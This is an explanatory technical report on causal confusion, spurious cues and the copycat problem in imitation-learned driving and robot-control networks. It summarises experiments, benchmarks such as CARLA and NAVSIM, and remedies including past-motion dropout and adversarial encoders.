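# Causal confusion and shortcut cues in imitation-learned driving policies

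## How driving networks learn by imitation and how they are tested

Causal confusion is a fault in driving networks that learn by copying a driver. Such a network trains on recordings that pair sensor data with the driver's actions. It can learn to base its actions on something that merely accompanied the driver's, such as the car's own falling speed, instead of the pedestrian or red light that made the driver brake. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes it as a challenge that has lasted nearly two decades, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still counts it as unsolved. Researchers can look for the fault inside the network, change the network's inputs and measure its outputs, or let it drive and see what goes wrong. Different methods exposed different known cases, which matters to anyone trying to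 find new ones before they reach the road.

### Behavior cloning

A conventional self-driving system uses separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third, usually a set of hand-written rules, chooses the path. An end-to-end system replaces these modules with a single trainable network that maps raw sensor data to a plan or control commands. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, a simple network from 1988 that used input from a camera and a laser range finder to steer.

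Most end-to-end systems acquire their driving ability through imitation learning, usually in its plainest form, behavior cloning. Someone records an expert, who may be a human driver or a program that drives a simulated car, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation at the same moment. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training objective as

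$$\min_{\theta} \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_{\theta}(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is an observation, $y_i$ is the action or path that the expert chose, and $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. The network $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's output departs from what the expert did. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the recordings. The formula has no term for the expert's reasons, so using an input that helps to predict the action lowers the loss whether or not that input caused the action.

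The observation nearly always includes camera images. Many networks also take lidar (distances measured by laser) and ego status, which is the speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle, the car that the network drives. Ego status often comes with a navigation command such as "turn left". A policy in the narrow sense outputs steering, throttle and brake, while a planner outputs a path that a separate controller follows. Chen and colleagues saw no clear performance gap between the two, and people often use "policy" for both. Newer models built on language models may output the path as a string of tokens, the units in which language models produce text, but they still train on what the expert did.

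Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a network of 1.36 million parameters on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, with the simulator's autopilot as the expert. Twenty times a second, the network receives a window of the last five frames (a quarter of a second) of camera, lidar, motion and lane data, and outputs throttle, brake and steering. Almost 90 percent of the training windows show the car going straight and only 2 percent contain any braking, so a network that never braked would have an average brake error of at most about 0.02 on that set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The released policy's error on held-out data was 0.017. It is hard to tell from such an average whether a network brakes for the right reason, or at all.

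### Distribution shift

A cloned policy learns from situations produced by the expert's driving, but when it drives, it faces situations produced by its own actions. If it steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows a view that a careful expert seldom recorded, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy creates by its own driving. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call it covariate shift.

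Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose that the policy $\pi$ chooses wrongly at a rate $\epsilon$ per decision in the expert's situations, and that a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of the whole drive and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square has a simple source. Each of the $T$ decisions carries a chance $\epsilon$ of a first mistake, and that mistake may lead into unfamiliar territory where the policy errs at every decision that remains, of which there can be nearly $T$.

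Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, so $T$ is 1,200 for one minute of driving. With an error rate of one in a thousand, $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,440. This exceeds 1,200, the total if the policy failed at every decision, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, though, and Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision, on routes both inside and outside the training set, with no other traffic on the road.

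The usual fix is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers let the policy drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the data and train again. The extra error then grows with $T\epsilon$, about 1.2 in the example, instead of $T^2\epsilon$. But the expert must be available to give these answers, which Spencer and colleagues point out is impractical in many settings where the expert is human.

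### Spurious cues and causal confusion

A spurious cue, or shortcut, is an input that predicts the expert's action in the training data without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and explains why ordinary testing misses such cues. Developers test a network on held-out data, recordings that they kept out of training. The expert drove in those recordings too, so the cue still predicts the expert's actions, and a network that relies on it passes. Once the policy drives, its own actions affect the cue, which can then stop predicting the right action.

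Spencer and colleagues describe how this might happen at a yellow light, with a network that receives its own previous action as an input. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking the next, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If the network brakes by mistake on the road, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it brakes again.

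Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on spurious cues instead of the causes of the expert's actions, and so fails when the policy itself drives. A network with such a shortcut has low error on both its training recordings and held-out ones, unlike networks with two more familiar faults. A network that lacks skill has high error even on its training recordings. An overfitted network has low error on those but high error on held-out recordings, because it has fitted peculiarities of its training examples.

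Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) drew up this classification for neural networks in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they illustrate it with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it sorted new pictures of the same kind well but did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have had the same pattern.

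*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes behavior-cloned policies that rely on a shortcut and achieve better training and validation losses on the expert's data, but fail catastrophically on a robot or a car. A developer who picks the network with the lowest validation loss may therefore be picking one that relies on a shortcut.

A policy that has a low held-out error but drives badly is not necessarily relying on a spurious cue. The recordings may just contain no example of how to recover from a first small mistake. Spencer and colleagues also object to describing the problem in causal terms. They argue that all the variables in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues are observed, so no hidden common cause distorts the relation between situation and action. With unlimited data that covered every situation, they argue, behavior cloning would learn the right policy. They attribute the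 failures to finite data, or to a network that cannot represent what the expert does, and say the errors gather around inputs that the policy's own actions disturb. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, similarly advises engineers to look for the causes of imitation failures in data coverage, the length of the input history, training choices and distribution shift.

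The objection seems statistically right, but it changes little in practice. Real recordings are finite, and an engineer whose car will not start moving still needs a test that can separate the effect of one input from the others to find out which input the network depends on.

### Four kinds of test

An open-loop test compares the network's predictions with recorded driving, usually by measuring the distance between the predicted path and the one the expert took. Because the predictions do not affect what happens next, the test measures agreement with the expert only in situations the expert encountered, and the policy never has to recover from its own errors. Chen and colleagues add that a distance measure penalizes sound choices that the recorded driver did not make, such as merging a moment later.

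Researchers use interpretability tools to examine a network's internals or to attribute its output to parts of its input. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that the output mainly depends on. An attention map shows the weights the network uses to combine different parts of its input. A probe is a small additional model that researchers train to recover a quantity, such as the car's speed, from the network's internal activity. These tools show what information is present in the network or estimate how much it contributes to the output.

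In an input intervention, researchers change, remove or add one input, hold the rest fixed and measure the change in the output. They might set the reported speed to zero, or erase a pedestrian from the image and check whether the planned path stays the same. This measures the input's effect directly, because the researchers set its value themselves instead of using whatever value occurs in ordinary driving.

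In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions determine the inputs it receives next. The test can reveal failures such as collisions, missed turns, or staying stopped at a green light, but it does not by itself identify which input caused them.

Researchers often combine these methods. They can alter a single recorded frame and compare the planner's outputs for the original and altered versions, or withhold the speed reading for an entire closed-loop run. A related control is the blind baseline, a planner that receives no current camera input. Its score measures how much of a benchmark can be completed without seeing the scene.

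This report treats input interventions as a separate kind of test from interpretability tools, although some researchers would classify both as interpretability. An intervention is an experiment on the network's behavior, which requires only feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, without examining its internals. Whether interpretability tools found the known shortcuts, or only illustrated them after another test had found them, depends on this distinction.

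### The simulator, the datasets and the benchmarks

Much of the closed-loop evidence comes from CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). The network sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the simulator and receives new sensor readings in return. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, includes other traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. Yang and colleagues class it as fully closed-loop.

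The nuScenes dataset, which is used for open-loop testing, contains 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, with data from six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019, *nuScenes*) built it for detecting and tracking objects, and planning researchers also adopted it. It is poorly suited to planning research because the car drives straight in about 75 percent of its scenarios.

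*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which combines a simulator with a dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The simulator can run open-loop tests, in which it plays a recording back, or closed-loop tests, in which the planner moves the car. In closed-loop tests, other vehicles can follow their recorded paths or react through a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians and cyclists always follow the recording.

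NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test in which the planner receives real sensor data once and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then follows that path without giving the planner new input, and the surrounding traffic does not react. The score depends on collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, safety margins and comfort, not on closeness to the recorded path. Yang and colleagues regard this first version as open-loop testing with simulated metrics. They call its successor, NAVSIM v2, pseudo-closed-loop because it adds a second stage with synthetic observations that depend on what the planner did in the first.

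The NAVSIM benchmark also excludes easy scenes. Before filtering, a car that only held its speed and heading scored 79 percent, compared with 91 percent for human drivers. After filtering, the same car scored 22 percent and the humans scored 95 percent.

Some closed-loop tests use traffic that does not respond to the tested car. The CARLA-based benchmark in *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps other road users on their recorded paths whatever that car does, so a collision does not always mean the policy made a mistake.

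## The dashboard brake light example and the experiments behind it

In an example from de Haan and colleagues, two networks of the same design learn from the same drives. Model A receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians and drives well, while model A drives badly because it brakes only when the light is already on. De Haan and colleagues treat model A's worse driving, despite its having more information, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

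The road test of these two cars is a hypothetical example, although the paper describes it as if it had happened and later papers retell it. The actual experiments used a simple simulated car in a valley, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari video games.

### Why the light predicts braking

A structural causal model gives each variable a function that computes it from its direct causes and random outside influences. Its graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the model for imitation learning, $X^t$ is the observation at time $t$, with parts $X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n$ such as the pedestrian and the brake light, and $A^t$ is the expert's action. The parts that the expert reacts to have arrows to $A^t$, and the rest, which have none, are called nuisance variables.

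The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence every part of the current observation. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is now on. If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago, the pedestrian is probably still there, and the driver brakes again. So the light tends to be on when the driver brakes, although the light does not cause the braking. $Z^t$ is a confounder, a common cause that makes the light and the braking correlate.

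An invented example shows how strong the correlation can be. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and a pedestrian is in the road twice, for 50 frames each time. The driver brakes in exactly those 100 frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The light is then on in 100 frames, and the driver brakes in 98 of them. It is off in the other 900, and the driver brakes in only 2 of them, the first frame of each stop. A network that copied the light would be right in 996 frames. But when that network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

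### Seeing the light on and switching it on

The expression $p(A \mid X)$ is the probability of an action among the recorded frames in which $X$ happened to have a certain value, while $p(A \mid do(X))$ is the probability of the action after someone has set $X$ to that value. On the graph, the *do* operation deletes every arrow into $X$ and keeps all the others.

In the invented recording, the probability of braking is 98 percent when the light is on and about 0.2 percent when it is off. If someone switched the light on by hand in every frame, the driver would still brake for the pedestrian in the same 100 frames, so the probability of braking would be 10 percent. It would also be 10 percent if someone switched the light off in every frame, so the light has no effect on the driver. In the same test, model A's braking would follow the light, revealing its error. *Causal Imitation Learning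 Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) frames the learner's problem the same way. The learner has to predict what the expert would do if someone set the current state, and probabilities taken from recordings may not provide that.

De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that matches the expert under every such intervention must have identified the right causes. The same notation makes the objection from Spencer and colleagues more precise. By the standard definition, confounding exists only where $p(A \mid do(X))$ differs from $p(A \mid X)$, and the two need not differ when $X$ is the complete observation, including the pedestrian. In the invented recording, the driver brakes for the pedestrian whether or not the light is on. A learner could discover this from enough frames in which the pedestrian is visible and the light is off, but the recording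 has only two such frames. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning would fail even with unlimited recordings if a cause were missing from the data altogether.

### The experiments

The experiments added a cue like the brake light to tasks that cloning could otherwise handle. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward.

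De Haan and colleagues trained two policies per task, with the same network design and demonstrations. One policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar and Hopper this was an additional number in the list of measurements, and in the Atari games it was a small white number printed on the screen. The other policy received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and saw the unmodified screen in the Atari games.

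All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they played, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did as well. In Pong, the policy trained on screens with the printed number had a lower validation loss than the one trained on clean screens, but it earned less reward.

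De Haan and colleagues found this by adding one input, training again and comparing how the two policies played, without looking inside the networks. The experiment shows that a visible trace of the last action is enough to cause the fault. Because the researchers added the trace themselves, it cannot show how often ordinary driving data contain one. For that they relied on other groups' results, such as those of Wang and colleagues. When those researchers gave their driving networks the car's past path, the networks predicted held-out data better but drove worse.

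Statistics on the recordings alone did not identify the causes. In MountainCar, the two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the previous action carried 0.654, so the strength of the correlation did not distinguish causes from non-causes. A standard causal discovery method measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three added almost none (0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits), so the method would have classified none of them as a cause. This happens because the previous state and action in MountainCar determine the current state exactly, which leaves nothing for the current state to add. De Haan and colleagues expect the same in many realistic tasks, and conclude that finding the causes requires active intervention.

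Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with stronger optimization and different kinds of network, and report that plain cloning then gave "reasonable results". Other groups have still found the effect. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the printed-number test to 27 Atari games. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues used human players as experts in 15 games, tuned the training settings and trained eight networks per game. Plain cloning scored lower with the printed action in all 15, but the size of the drop depended on the game, from about 1 percent in Freeway to 64 percent in DemonAttack.

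### Searching for the right inputs

If $n$ input variables might each be a cause or not, there are $2^n$ possible answers. MountainCar, with its added input, has 3 variables and 8 candidate subsets, while Hopper has 14 variables and 16,384. Training a separate policy for each subset soon becomes impractical, so de Haan and colleagues trained one network to stand in for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\ G])$$

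Here $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and $X \odot G$ sets an input to zero wherever $G$ has a zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose actual value is zero. During training, $G$ is random, so the network learns to act on any subset of its inputs. Fixing $G$ afterwards gives the policy for the subset that $G$ selects.

The next step is to find the right $G$. One way is to run the policies:

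1. Pick a subset, let its policy run for one episode and record the total reward.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the subset, which gives each variable a weight.
3. Pick the next subset at random, with a preference for variables that have high weights, and repeat.
4. At the end, keep the most probable subset.

The regression avoids most of the work of scoring every subset because it needs only one weight per variable. It assumes that the variables' contributions are additive.

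The other way is to ask the expert. The algorithm runs the policies for random subsets for a while and picks the states where those policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in those states, and the algorithm scores each subset by how well its policy matches the answers. A state where the pedestrian is visible and the light is off would be ideal to ask about.

### Comparison with DAgger

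DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, can also break a shortcut, but without identifying any variable. Model A would drive toward a pedestrian without braking, the light would stay off, and the expert would label those frames "brake". After enough of these frames, the light would no longer predict the right action in the enlarged dataset, and further training would push the model to rely on the pedestrian instead. DAgger's full guarantee is $uT\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty over the rest of the drive. When a single mistake can be unrecoverable, $u$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

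On MountainCar and Hopper, both searches found the true causes. After tens of episodes, the search that ran policies nearly matched the reward of the policy without the extra input. The search that queried the expert raised the reward only part of the way to that level, but it got higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Another baseline, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL did about as well with the previous action as without it, but took roughly 1,500 episodes of practice.

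The Atari results were more mixed. Running policies restored reward to its clean-screen level in Pong and UpNDown and improved it in Enduro. Querying the expert did not work in any of the three games. De Haan and colleagues attributed this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. To check what the search had selected in Pong, they randomized the variables it had rejected and redrew the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place, while the printed number changed. This check examined the internal representation, but only after the fault was known.

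The method has limits that matter for a car. It needs variables that separate causes from nuisances, which camera pixels don't provide. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and this step itself lowered the reward somewhat. When they mixed the three MountainCar variables together, the reward fell from -137 to -145 for the search that ran policies and from -140 to -165 for the search that queried the expert. The method also needs either an expert who will answer queries or a safe place to run bad candidates. A candidate that relies on the brake light would have to drive before the search could reject it, so in practice the search needs a simulator.

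Some inputs are harder to handle than the brake light, which can be removed without harm because a driver never needs it. A car's own speed is a legitimate reason to brake earlier or later, but a policy can also use it as a shortcut. A search that can only keep or drop each input has no good option for speed, because keeping it leaves the shortcut available and dropping it removes useful information.

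### The brake light in a driving simulator

In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) built a close version of the original example. They drew icons along the top of the camera images in CARLA, with a red circle for a brake light and arrows for the previous steering and throttle. In their remedy, a vision-language model picks out the objects that matter in each scene, and training penalizes activity in the driving network's image features away from those objects.

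On the routes it had trained on, the policy with this remedy had a driving score of 62.4 without the icons and 44.7 with them. The score combines progress, safety and efficiency. The icons lowered it by more than a quarter, even though the policy was trained to ignore irrelevant parts of the image. On new routes, the policy scored 30.2 without the icons and 26.8 with them, a difference within the margin of error for 20 runs.

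Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried a similar remedy with human eye tracking. They recorded where the players looked and trained the network to be most active in the same places. When the action was printed on the screen, this raised scores by an average of 27 percent over plain cloning. But in 11 of the 15 games, scores were still lower than plain cloning achieved without the printed action. They also say the method does not address cues spread over time, such as the car's own past motion.

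### Causes that the recording leaves out

Some recent work concerns causes that the learner cannot observe. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so a learner whose data omit holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, divide such hidden confounders into those the expert can see and those no one can. They write the recorded action as

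$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded state, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u^o_t$ is what the expert saw but the recording lacks, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise, such as wind, that affects both states and actions. Ordinary cloning goes wrong because recent noise has left traces in the recorded history, so the clone learns to reproduce the noise along with the expert's decisions. The remedy uses only history from at least $k$ steps back, which is old enough to be independent of the current noise but still helps to predict the current state. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. Training looks for a policy whose errors average to zero given that older history.

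In tests on three simulated robots, the expert knew a changing target speed that the recordings left out. The new method beat the alternatives, and plain cloning learned nothing useful. The method requires that the noise simply adds to the action and that someone knows, at least roughly, how long the noise lasts.

Shao and colleagues present the brake light as a special case, in which the road hazard is a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light. The example fits awkwardly because they class the hazard as noise that the expert cannot see, yet a driver who brakes for a hazard has normally seen it. They also acknowledge that the confounders are in the observations in the problem de Haan and colleagues studied. Their method seems better suited to a driver who reacts to something the sensors missed, such as a siren, than to a network whose input includes the pedestrian but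 which uses the light instead.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, show how a hidden cause can conceal a shortcut. In their simulation, an ant robot walks through a maze with a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot, which affects how the expert steers. They trained three imitation methods, including GAIL, with and without the compass reading. As long as the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, both versions earned similar returns. When the pattern changed, the success rate of all three methods with the compass fell to zero percent on the medium-sized maze. Without it, they succeeded in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 88 percent for the expert. However, the researchers had to supply the causal diagram themselves to know that they should leave out the compass.

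The policies controlled the robot in both conditions, so the test was closed-loop, but the fault did not appear until the wind changed. Unlike a brake light, which responds to the policy's own driving, the wind does not depend on what the robot does.

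## Copying the previous action: the copycat problem

Researchers have sometimes found that policies given more past images predicted held-out recordings more accurately but drove worse. This is unexpected because past images can add useful information. A single camera image does not show how fast the other cars are moving, or that a pedestrian has just stepped behind a parked van, but several recent images could show both.

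The usual explanation is the copycat problem, in which a policy infers the previous action from its observation history and repeats it. De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen to study this kind of fault. In ordinary driving footage, a few successive frames already show what the driver was just doing.

### Early signs that history can harm driving

LeCun, Muller and colleagues described the problem in 2005, before there was evidence for it. Their paper, *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, presents a half-meter-long truck that steered around obstacles using one pair of camera images at a time. Several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but they would also have revealed the current rate of turn. Because a driver's steering changes slowly, that rate is an excellent guide to the next steering angle. LeCun and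 colleagues argued that a network given successive frames would just hold its current turn, and the robot would drive in circles. They report no trial of such a network.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, faced the same risk at the self-driving company Waymo. They trained a planner on about 60 days of real driving. Its input was an overhead drawing of the scene, which included the car's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of points. They warned that a planner with this input may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. Such a planner would never stop when driving on its own, because nothing would make it start slowing down.

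Their remedy was past-motion dropout. In half of the training examples, they erased the trail of the car's past positions and left only its current position, so the network had to predict the driver's next action from other inputs. This also removed information about the car's speed, which no other input gave. In one such example, the planner's prediction of the next position was very uncertain along the direction of travel.

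In simulation, even the simplest of the five models that Bansal and colleagues compared stopped for stop signs and red lights. They also ran their final model in 20 scenes with and without the stop sign drawn in, and it behaved correctly every time. This input intervention shows that the model responded to the sign, but not that dropout was the reason, because all five models used dropout.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) compared driving policies with and without the car's past positions as input. The policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, after training on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Each policy received a camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the drawing also showed the car's past positions. Each policy drove ten times in each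 of eight new places. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's autopilot took over, which counted as an intervention.

| Overhead drawing | Held-out error | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| With past positions | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |

Wang and colleagues call the held-out measure perplexity, but they describe it as a negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the policy gave the expert's action rose from 37 to 43 percent. They report interventions and collisions per 100 meters, but those units are doubtful. They also report an average distance between interventions of 269 without the past positions and 145 with them, which in meters would mean less than one intervention per 100 meters. Whatever the units, the policy with history predicted better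 and drove worse on all three driving measures. The same happened when they drew the overhead view with north at the top instead of the direction of travel.

Copying may not explain the whole difference. Results varied widely between runs, and adding a road map instead of the past positions raised interventions just as much, to 2.99, without improving the held-out score. Collisions rose less with the map, to 4.12. Wang and colleagues blamed behavior cloning for fitting the expert's data too closely and did not single out copying.

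Later papers on the copycat problem cite all three of these works as reports that history makes driving worse, but only Wang and colleagues measured this effect. The problem therefore first showed up in a closed-loop test that compared policies trained with and without history.

### How a policy can copy an action it never receives

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the problem and proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. Driving can meet both conditions. A driver waiting at a light brakes for many frames in a row, and two successive images in which the street does not move show that the car is standing still. The previous action was already a confounder in the causal model of de Haan and colleagues, and here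 the policy can infer it from the observations.

Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The driver brakes at a red light for the first 60, then accelerates on green for the remaining 40. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in frame 61 (assuming the driver was also braking just before the recording began). It scores 99 percent here and on any held-out recording like this one. When the policy drives, however, the previous action is its own. It braked in frame 60, so it keeps braking after the light turns green, and the car never sets off.

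Now suppose that a second policy watches the light but misreads it in two frames during the red phase. It would set off on green, but it is right in only 98 frames, so training favors the copier. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, put this as an inequality. Training prefers copying when

$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

The left side is the average squared error, on the recordings, of the policy that would drive best. The right side is the fraction of frames that are changepoints, which a copier gets wrong. In the example, the left side is larger, at 0.02 compared with 0.01. The argument's authors concede that it is not a proof, since a third policy might drive well and also predict better than the copier.

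The inequality implies that copying becomes more attractive when scenes are hard to read, because the left side grows. A higher frame rate also favors copying, by shrinking the right side. At twice the rate, the recording in the example would have 200 frames but still only one change.

Recorded driving is less extreme than the example. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined CARLA100, a dataset of 100 hours of simulated driving. They measured the squared change in steering and acceleration from one frame to the next, with both on a scale from -1 to 1. The squared change was below 0.001 in 69 percent of frames and at least 0.1 in 9 percent.

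### Measuring how predictable a policy's actions are

If a policy copies its previous action, its next action should be easy to predict from its earlier ones. In 2020, Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies received the robot's joint positions at the last two time steps, but not the joint velocities. For each robot, the researchers collected runs controlled by the expert and by the clone. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, and measured its error on runs not used for training.

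The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots. The prediction error was about 3 times lower for the clone on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 times lower on Humanoid. Visible failures included a walking robot that fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones that never started to move.

The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because it rests on six tasks of very different difficulty. A clone may also be more predictable without copying previous actions, because training to minimize average error tends to smooth out random variation in the expert's actions, and smoother actions are easier to guess. Smoothing is a less plausible explanation for the knee that would not bend.

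In five of the six robot tasks, clones that received two observations scored higher than clones that received one, but they still fell well short of the expert. A developer who compared only those two clones would have concluded that the added history was helping and missed that copying the previous action was holding the better clone back.

In that paper, Wen and colleagues used a traffic light to explain the idea but did not test driving. They reported no significant improvement from their remedy in experiments with images, and called causal confusion in image-based control an open question.

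### History with and without a speed reading

The 2021 experiments moved to camera images and driving in CARLA. The policies trained on CARLA100 and drove 100 test routes in NoCrash-Dense, the benchmark's densest traffic setting. One kind of policy received only the newest image, and the other also received the previous six.

When both also received the car's speed, the single-image policy completed 42.7 percent of routes and the policy with history completed 33.0 percent. When Wen and colleagues withheld the speed, the order reversed. The single-image policy fell to 9.2 percent, while the one with history completed 25.7 percent. They suggest that in CARLA100, which comes mostly from light traffic, the car's own speed was the main thing a single image lacked. With speed available, history had little to add besides the opportunity to copy. (A speed reading can itself become a shortcut, both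 for cars that have stopped and for planners that score well from ego status alone.)

This partly explains why earlier results conflicted. Whether history helps or harms depends on how much the current observation leaves out, and a policy can copy the previous action in either case.

The 2021 experiments also show how an open-loop test can detect the problem. With speed available, history lowered the average error on held-out frames from 0.0146 to 0.0140. But in the 10% of frames where past actions were the worst guide to the next one, it raised the error from 0.042 to 0.048. These are the frames in which the driver reacts to something, such as a light changing. The increase doesn't show in the overall average because the other 90% of frames outweigh it.

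Wen and colleagues also applied a version of the predictability test to driving, measuring the error in predicting the next action from past ones. The error was 0.016 for the expert and 0.010 for the policy with history. Without speed as an input, the policy's error fell to 0.007, which suggests that it copied more in the setting where history was helping.

CARLA100 already included two standard protections against distribution shift: side cameras, and perturbations to a tenth of the expert's actions so that the recordings would show recoveries. The policy with history still drove worse than the single-image policy when both received the car's speed as input.

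### Remedies

Bansal and colleagues' dropout is the simplest remedy. Other researchers adapted it to camera images by randomly erasing past frames during training, but this version made little difference to the number of completed routes in CARLA.

**An adversary.** The 2020 remedy splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observation history into a list of features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action from the features. The encoder trains to make this hard. If it removed everything about the previous action, though, it would also remove most of what the decoder needs, because the previous and current actions are usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action $a_t$ as well:

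$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\, KL\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t}, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss. The second penalizes the information the encoder passes on, measured by how far the distribution of its features, $p_E(e_t)$, is from plain noise. The last contains the adversary's error in predicting the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $a_t$ and the average features $\mu_{e_t}$. The adversary is trained to reduce this error and the encoder to increase it, while $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the weight of each term. Removing information that the adversary can already infer from $a_t$ would not increase its error, so the encoder can keep the information that the two actions share.

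On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the remedy raised the reward from the plain clone's 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A version with the adversary but without the information penalty had over ten times the plain clone's error on held-out data, yet its reward was 683, more than twice the clone's.

The adversary made little difference to driving from images. In CARLA, policies trained with it completed slightly more routes than plain cloning in the 2021 experiments and slightly fewer in those of Chuang and colleagues. Both differences were well within the variation between training runs. Chuang and colleagues attribute the lack of clear improvement to the size and complexity of image input, which adversarial training handles poorly.

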